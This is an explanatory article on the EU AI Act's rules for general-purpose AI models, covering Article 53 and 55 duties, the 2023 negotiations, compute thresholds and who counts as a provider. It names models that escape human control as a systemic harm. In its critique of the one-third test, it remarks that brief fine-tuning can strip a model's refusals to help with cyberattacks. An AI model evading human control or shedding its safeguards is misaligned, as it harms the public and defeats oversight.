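# EU rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

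## What are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and who administers them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. The legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many applications. Providers, the companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market, have had duties under Chapter V since 2 August 2025. The European Commission,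 the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Heavier duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as models with systemic risk, meaning roughly that harm from them could spread across the EU market or society as a whole.

### A law about uses, with one chapter about models

Most of the Act has little to do with models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law sets rules for "specific uses of AI", which are stricter for uses that could do more harm. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It classes a longer list of uses as high-risk, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Anyone who sells a high-risk tool must first set up risk management, logging and human oversight for it. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject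 to lighter disclosure rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves other AI systems unregulated. An estimate made while it was being drafted, which the Commission still repeats, put these at 85% of all AI systems.

All these rules apply to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from AI models. According to Recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties.)

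Suppose a company trains a large language model, which learns to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. The model is a very large file of numbers with some code to run it. The company then adds a chat window and user accounts and offers the result to the public as a chatbot, which is a system. A recruitment agency pays for access to the same model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. That tool is also a system, and is classed as high-risk. The company is responsible for the model under Chapter V and for its chatbot under the disclosure rules. The agency, as a "downstream provider", is responsible for the ranking tool under the high-risk rules.

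The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are programs that take in information from their surroundings and act on it. The Act has no separate category for them. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and has some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

The law already covers what people do with a model, but there are two reasons to regulate the model as well. First, the recruitment agency cannot meet its own duties unless it understands what the model does well and badly, and the developer is the one who knows. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this reason, explaining that many downstream systems are built on general-purpose models, so the models' providers need to understand them well enough to help everyone further along the chain comply. Second, some dangers come with the model whatever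 anyone builds on it. A model that can help an amateur break into computer networks has that capability in both the recruitment tool and the chatbot, even if only one of the two companies has thought about it.

### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 sets out what every provider of a general-purpose AI model must do. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four main duties:

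- The provider must write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- It must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want machines to mine their work.
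- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) public are exempt from the first two duties. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, on top of those in Article 53. According to Arab 48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways people could misuse it). They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical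 infrastructure from cyberattack. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

A model usually falls in the upper tier because of the amount of computation used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps), according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these articles. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

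Apart from copyright, Article 53 is about disclosure, so a provider could comply fully by describing an unsafe model accurately and publishing its training summary. Only Article 55 requires a company to address the danger itself. However, the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and neither article requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model. Much therefore depends on how companies and regulators interpret words such as "assess" and "mitigate".

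### The timetable, and what the AI Omnibus changed

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |

The duties apply a year before enforcement begins because parts of the Act start on different dates. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V applies from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which contains the fines for model providers, does not apply from that date. The Commission's powers to investigate those providers are in Chapter IX, which follows the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

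For twelve months, companies had legal duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. The European Commission reports that during that year its AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risk. The Office still regards these dialogues as its first tool and reserves its formal powers, which include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, for cases where dialogue is not enough.

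Because of the 2027 deadline, two models from the same company can be under different obligations at the same time. A model launched in 2024 has until August 2027 to comply, while one launched in 2026 had to comply from the start. As Arab 48 points out, knowing who developed a model is not enough to determine which duties apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its powers over model providers. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028. The recitals cite late technical standards and the slow creation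 of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The Omnibus also added the ninth banned practice, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported.

The Omnibus left the rules on classifying models and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 as legislators wrote them in 2024. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56. As a result, the rules for models apply well before the high-risk rules that make up much of the rest of the Act. In the example above, the developer must already give the recruitment agency information about the model so that the agency can comply with obligations that do not bind it until December 2027.

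The Omnibus's only change to Chapter V concerns codes of practice, the voluntary documents that show providers how to comply. Under the old Article 56, the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, which is a binding decision. It can no longer do so, and instead assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment. According to Recital 41, the change was justified because such codes have "limited legal effect" anyway. Article 53 still refers to an "approved code of practice" although the approval procedure has gone, but Recital 41 explains that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

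### Who administers the rules

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission has exclusive competence over these models, so national regulators cannot bring their own enforcement cases under Chapter V.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, as distinct from models, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus transferred some of this supervision to the AI Office. With exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products, the Office now has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from another firm in the same group. It also has sole charge of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. In the example, the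 Office would therefore supervise both the language model and the developer's own chatbot, and a national authority would supervise the recruitment tool.

This is a lot of work for a small staff. A few days before the enforcement date, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The Omnibus requires that the Office have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The Office can cite this provision in budget negotiations, but it does not guarantee specific funding or staffing levels.

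Three other bodies have advisory roles but cannot fine a provider or order it to change a model. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, has one representative from each member state and helps coordinate how the Act works across the EU. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when assessing a code of practice. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, advise the AI Office on technical questions about models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, convened the panel on 9 October 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes. The Advisory Forum brings the views of industry, start-ups, civil society and academia to the Board and the Commission.

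### The documents that fill in the law

The articles are brief. Article 55, for example, requires companies to assess systemic risks but gives little detail about which risks, how often or by what method. Three documents from July 2025 supply the detail, and their legal force varies.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies, civil society and others, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

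The Commission's Guidelines explain which models and companies the duties cover, including when a firm that trains somebody else's model further becomes a provider itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, this happens only in exceptional cases, and not every such modification creates a new model. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act definitively. A company would still be unwise to ignore them, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation they set out.

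The AI Office's template for training-data summaries, a form with headings to complete, is the only one of the three that providers have to use. Article 53 requires providers to follow it in their public summaries, whether or not they have signed the Code.

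## How did rules for models enter a law about uses of AI?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 without rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament and the national governments added these rules over the next two and a half years. In the last weeks of negotiation, their disagreement about them delayed the whole law.

### Drafts from before ChatGPT

The Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, then each adopt a position. Both must accept the same final text.

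The 2021 proposal worked like product-safety law. Its heaviest duties fell on whoever sold an AI system for a purpose on the high-risk list, so whether they applied depended on what the seller intended the system to do. But a large language model has no single intended purpose. Under the proposal, the recruitment agency from the earlier example would have had to do all the checks on its ranking tool, and Chapter V's requirement to explain the underlying model to the agency did not yet exist.

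Officials in the Council noticed the gap within months and at first wanted to make it explicit. A draft from late 2021, discussed in the forum post *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". Putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act, and anyone who gave it a high-risk purpose would become the responsible provider. In May 2022, France, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of that year, instead presented a text with requirements for these systems and a definition that included open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Eighteen months later, France was among the main opponents of binding rules for models.

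The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Under that position, if a general-purpose system could be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet an adapted version of the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission would make the adaptations later through implementing acts. A provider would be exempt if it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) objected that providers' obligations were too important to leave for the Commission to decide after the law had passed.

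OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the ministers adopted their position, which was too late to affect it.

### Parliament's duties for every foundation model

Parliament had another six months to work on its own text. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer describes how the success of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) forced legislators to reconsider how they had divided responsibility between model developers, system providers and users. She adds that developers could now reach end users directly through programming interfaces, which made the old distinction between component supplier and product maker harder to apply.

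On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The new Article 28b covered "foundation models", models that are trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that the duties fell on providers, not users, and that providers of generative AI had additional duties.

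The official text of the amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) published the following January, was demanding. Before release, a provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- use only datasets that had gone through suitable data governance, including checks for bias;
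- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and cybersecurity, for instance by having independent experts evaluate the model;
- write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers, and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. All these duties would have applied to models of any size, including open-source ones.

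Initially, the Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems according to their possible high-risk uses and let the Commission specify the requirements. Parliament wanted to regulate the model before anyone built a system on it, and put the requirements in the law itself.

### The Spanish proposal

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle such differences in trilogues, closed meetings where their negotiators work towards a common text. The first took place on the evening of Parliament's vote. In the second half of 2023, Spain held the Council presidency and so negotiated for the 27 governments.

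On 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing note for national delegations, set out a possible compromise. All providers of foundation models would have to document and evaluate their models and give information to downstream providers. Those with "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and undergo regular adversarial testing by outside testers vetted by a new AI Office. Independent auditors would check their compliance. A third set of duties would cover general-purpose systems with very many users, provisionally defined as 10,000 business customers or 45 million end users. The note also raised the possibility of a levy on the companies the Office supervised to pay for its extra staff.

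After the trilogue of 24 October, this looked like the basis for a deal. Parliament dropped its plan to put the same duties on every foundation model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, and the stricter rules would mainly have affected large non-European companies. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, began drafting their own criteria for "high-impact" models, with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

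### Three governments and two start-ups

Europe's two prominent developers of large language models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, both took part in the lobbying. On the day of the October trilogue, Aleph Alpha, two smaller German companies and the European AI Forum, an association of AI businesses, issued *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement on the Spanish plan. Mistral went further and led a push to take models out of the Act entirely, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in AIPressRoom's *EU 'final' talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*.

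According to the think tank CEPA, France and other governments also feared that heavy restrictions would stop Mistral and Aleph Alpha from competing in a fast-growing market. The companies' interests matched their governments' industrial policy. This doesn't prove that the companies dictated the governments' position, since a government can want a national champion without a company asking it to.

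In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected the tiered approach. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to the Reuters report in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have had to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would have been no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

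The three are the EU's largest countries, and the Council could hardly agree to a text if they all opposed it. Agence Europe reported that at a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency told Parliament's side that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Amnesty International called on the three governments not to compromise the law.

### Models or uses?

Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises the governments' argument that the Act regulates the application of AI and that the inherent risks lie in the application rather than in the technology. The same model can draft birthday messages and rank job applicants, but only the ranking can keep somebody from getting a job, and the Act already had rules for that. Regulating the model as well would add costs to the harmless uses, and Germany's digital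 minister, Volker Wissing, thought Europe would have to avoid regulating the technology if it wanted to compete with the world's best. Table.Media's *AI Act: Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) reported that the joint paper also warned against "untested norms".

The case for regulating models began with concerns about the products built on them. In its October note, the Spanish presidency argued, as the Commission does now, that downstream companies need information from the developer. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* cites earlier work by Maham and Küspert on the harms that unreliable and opaque models can cause, including discrimination, misinformation and breaches of privacy. Such a flaw in one model can appear in hundreds of products whose makers did not cause it and may be unable to fix it.

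The presidency also argued that some models might have capabilities that nobody yet fully understood, and that these could endanger life or public health on a large scale, or damage democracy through mass disinformation. The distinction between technology and application is less helpful for these risks, because someone who uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack will not register as the provider of a high-risk system. That leaves the developer as the only party the law can regulate.

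On this point the advocates of model rules seem to have had the better argument, but the three governments were right about how little anyone knew. The presidency was asking legislators to make companies manage systemic risks, while conceding that understanding of those risks was "still evolving" and that there were no tools for predicting or measuring the capabilities of the most advanced models.

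### Codes of practice as the bridge

The Commission proposed a compromise in which the law would require providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a code of practice, written later with the companies' participation, would spell out how. The presidency put a version of this to the member states in a second note with the same title. The Council of the EU circulated the note on 28 November, a day after the presidency had ruled out anything beyond codes of conduct.

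The presidency said the draft contained "only very limited obligations". These were close to those now in Articles 53 and 55. The draft no longer included the vetted outside testers and independent auditors from October. As in the final Act, a provider could follow an approved code or show the Commission that it complied in another way. The presidency also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk.

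In their joint paper, France, Germany and Italy had called for codes instead of statutory duties. Under the compromise, companies would have statutory duties whether or not they signed a code, and the Commission would eventually be able to enforce those duties with fines.

The final round of negotiations began on Wednesday 6 December 2023. After a first session of 22 hours, the negotiators had a provisional agreement on foundation models that was close to the Commission's compromise, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They then turned to police use of facial recognition and other disputes. They agreed on the whole Act shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks, Agence Europe reported.

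Parliament got binding duties, central enforcement and a public summary of training data for every model. It gave up Article 28b's requirement that all providers reduce risks, keeping it only for the upper tier. The three governments failed to keep models out of the law, but they did keep out the detailed requirements. They also won the open-source exemption, which suited Mistral because it had released its first model openly. The negotiators were settling the whole Act at once, so they also made trades on other parts of it. CEPA lists the exemption for military and defence uses among the things Parliament accepted in return.

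### Where 10^25 came from

In October the Spanish presidency had suggested using training compute as a stand-in for capability, because capability was hard to measure. It did not name a threshold, but wanted one that matched the best models expected in 2024 or 2025, so that the rules would cover the most advanced models once the Act was in force. *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, from RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, also recommended using compute, because regulators could easily measure and monitor it.

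On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that contained the first compute threshold in use, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Its reporting duties for general-purpose models started at 10^26 floating-point operations. The Spanish draft had the same number four weeks later, which suggests that the presidency borrowed it, although the presidency did not explain its choice. Separately, the draft presumed that a model had a significant impact on the market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

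By 7 December the figure in the agreed text was 10^25, ten times lower. Commission officials explained the figure at a press briefing the following Monday, which TechCrunch covered in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They said they had picked a number that would roughly capture the frontier models of the day. They would not say whether it covered GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, and they claimed that the negotiators had not discussed particular models. There were no official figures for those models' training compute, so companies would have to work out their own totals. The officials stressed that this was an initial threshold, which the Commission could raise or lower.

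That explains the purpose of the number, but not who asked for the change or what they offered in return. It does show that the aim had changed. In October the presidency wanted to cover the next generation of models, but by December the negotiators had settled on a figure for the current one. The number of business users stopped being a separate trigger and became one of the criteria for designating a model.

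Observers immediately disagreed about how many models the threshold would catch. Experts told Bloomberg that only GPT-4 would automatically meet it (Deutsch, 2023, *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*), and the law professor Philipp Hacker considered it too high in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, instead expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies than it had planned (Clark, 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). He wrote that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, roughly what he associated with the US threshold, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral. The number of models has since moved in the direction he expected, and by April 2026 tens of them were expected to pass the threshold within months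 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### Adoption

The member states, including France, Germany and Italy, unanimously endorsed the finished text on 2 February 2024, according to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes of practice, but drafting had not yet begun.

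## Which models and which companies do the rules cover?

A company has duties under Chapter V if it is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines both terms, but too loosely for many companies to tell whether they have these duties. The Commission's Guidelines therefore add numerical tests based on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The definition and the working test

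Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality" and be good at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. It does not matter how the developer releases it. The article gives self-supervision at scale, in which a model learns by predicting missing pieces of raw data, only as an example, so models that learn in other ways can qualify too. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

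None of this tells a developer how many tasks make a "wide range", or how well the model has to do them. Recital 98 gives a hint: a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a test with two parts. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if:

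- its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language (text, including code, or speech), or images or video from text.

The Commission chose language as a criterion because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower but flexible enough to include.

The Commission based the compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP on estimates for eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 x 10^22 to 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reports that a working paper from April 2025 had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the Act was not meant for the smallest models in its earlier sample, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research. The threshold still corresponds only roughly to a billion parameters. One of the eight models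 has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below it, while another has only 600 million and exceeds it because its developer trained it on so much text.

The test is only indicative, and a model can be an exception in either direction. The table shows how it applies to some of the Commission's examples.

| Model | Training compute | Right kind of output? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
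| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, text | No, too narrow |
| Model that only makes music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, sung words | No, too narrow |
| Model that only plays chess or predicts weather | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |

The speech transcriber meets both parts of the test, but the rules don't cover it because it can do only one narrow job. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), thought this was probably the most important point in the Guidelines and that many readers had missed it. A company can use a great deal of compute on a specialised model without having any duties under Chapter V.

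However, the Commission's examples are all fairly easy cases. They don't include a model trained only on medical texts that can answer questions, summarise and translate within medicine, for example. Its developer would have to decide whether these count as one narrow task or several distinct ones.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025 on their download page. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote in late July 2026 that guidelines on scope had come out on 18 July 2026, and Mondaq reposted the note in August. The 2026 date is almost certainly a mistake, because the note describes no change of content and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday. The text approved in July 2025 was formally a draft awaiting translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*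 (2025). The Commission has since issued it in all 24 official languages, and there is no sign of a later revision.

### How to count training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

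6 x (8 x 10^9) x (15 x 10^12) = 7.2 x 10^23 FLOP

That is about seven times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a fourteenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The formula works for large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but other designs need a different calculation.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the result is just over the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so for a model like this the choice of method could determine whether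 it exceeds the threshold. They must document their assumptions.

What a company has to include depends on which threshold it is checking. To find out whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, it needs the cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities:

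- pre-training (the main training run on a large body of data) and later training such as fine-tuning;
- generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the company throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count;
- the earlier training of any models whose weights it merges into the new one or uses as a starting point.

The company can leave out:

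- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and adversarial testing, provided they do not improve the model;
- failed experiments, and research that only taught its staff how to train more efficiently;
- the training of separate models that helped to train this one, such as reward models, which score its answers;
- repeated calculations that save memory.

The exclusion of separate models also covers distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The developer counts the compute used to generate non-public training examples with the larger model, but not the compute used to train the larger model, which may be far greater. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than its compute total suggests. The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure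 for now because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

When a developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the extra compute to its total. Under the April 2025 draft, a developer's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 x 10^21 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final version means companies don't have to start new paperwork after each large update. But a model can now cross the systemic-risk threshold some time after its release, so developers have to keep tracking its total compute.

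### Who is the provider?

Under Article 3(3), the provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether the provider charges for the model or where the provider is based.

If a bank pays a contractor to train a language model and then releases it under its own name, the bank is the provider. If a laboratory uploads its model to a repository run by another company, the laboratory is the provider, not the host. If a consortium builds a model, the European Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but depending on the case it could be the consortium as a whole.

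A company can place a model on the market by offering it for download, through a cloud service or through a programming interface that other software connects to. Building it into a chatbot or phone app also counts. So a developer that never sells its model separately is still a model provider if the public can use the model through its chatbot.

The recruitment agency in the earlier example does not become the language model's provider by building its ranking tool on the model. It becomes a provider only if it alters the model heavily enough.

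### When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

Recital 97 states that developers can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not explain when that happens or who is then responsible. The Commission considers the modifying company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

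Suppose the recruitment agency downloads the 8-billion-parameter model from the calculation above and trains it on another 50 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements:

6 x (8 x 10^9) x (50 x 10^9) = 2.4 x 10^21 FLOP

Training the original model took 7.2 x 10^23 FLOP, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 x 10^23 FLOP. The agency has used one hundredth of that amount, so it does not become a provider. To exceed the threshold, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used.

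If the agency doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP. The agency's limit would fall from about 5 trillion tokens to about 700 billion, so it has a good reason to ask the developer for the compute figure.

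Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. Because the developer still controls the weights, the Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the developer had modified the model.

A company that modifies a model enough to come under the rules has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

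The April 2025 draft would have covered many more companies. It set a fixed limit of about 3 x 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The agency would have reached that limit by training on a little over 60 billion tokens. The Commission switched to a relative limit because training a large model on the same additional data takes more compute than training a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the new limit, which it describes as mainly "forward-looking".

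### Criticism of the tests

In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers at DLA Piper objected that "significant change" is not specific enough and that companies will struggle to apply the one-third rule when they do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. The fallback figures deal with the second problem, but they make the limit stricter for most companies that lack this information.

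The vagueness of "significant change" is harder to fix, because compute measures the amount of training, not its effect. A short round of fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks using a tiny fraction of the original compute. That might change the risk far more than training on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary text. Under the Guidelines, the Commission could still treat whoever did this as a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it would not become a provider if it stayed below that figure.

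The Commission mainly defends its test for general-purpose models as simple. When the Guidelines came out, a spokesperson called the test fairly straightforward and said companies should find it easy to check whether it covered them, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. By then, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the compute threshold and another 126 that might be, so disputes over borderline cases could affect many models. The Commission also set the one-third limit high so that most companies can fine-tune models without becoming providers.

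Companies still complain that the distinctions are difficult to apply, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* notes. The AI Office has responded with more questions and answers on definitions and modified models. The European Commission has also promised to look for other measures of generality that smaller companies could use, possibly including benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). It has also promised to revise the Guidelines as technology and the market change.

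Companies have to work out for themselves whether the rules cover them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have checked their models against the criteria by then.

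## When does a model count as posing systemic risk?

A general-purpose AI model is subject to the heavier duties in Article 55 if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Many more models exceed that threshold now than when legislators chose it in 2023, and developers have learned to build capable models with less compute, so the threshold is now less useful for telling the most advanced models from the rest.

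### What the law means by systemic risk

The classification depends on two definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A risk is systemic if:

- it is specific to high-impact capabilities;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
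- it can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

According to Help Net Security, the Commission's current list of large-scale harms includes cyberattacks, incidents with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, and models that escape human control. It also includes harmful manipulation of people and dangers to their fundamental rights.

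A model can qualify without having many users. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities so well. Even with so few users, a single misuse might have affected a great many people. The article argues that such a model can be dangerous before anyone has decided what product to build with it.

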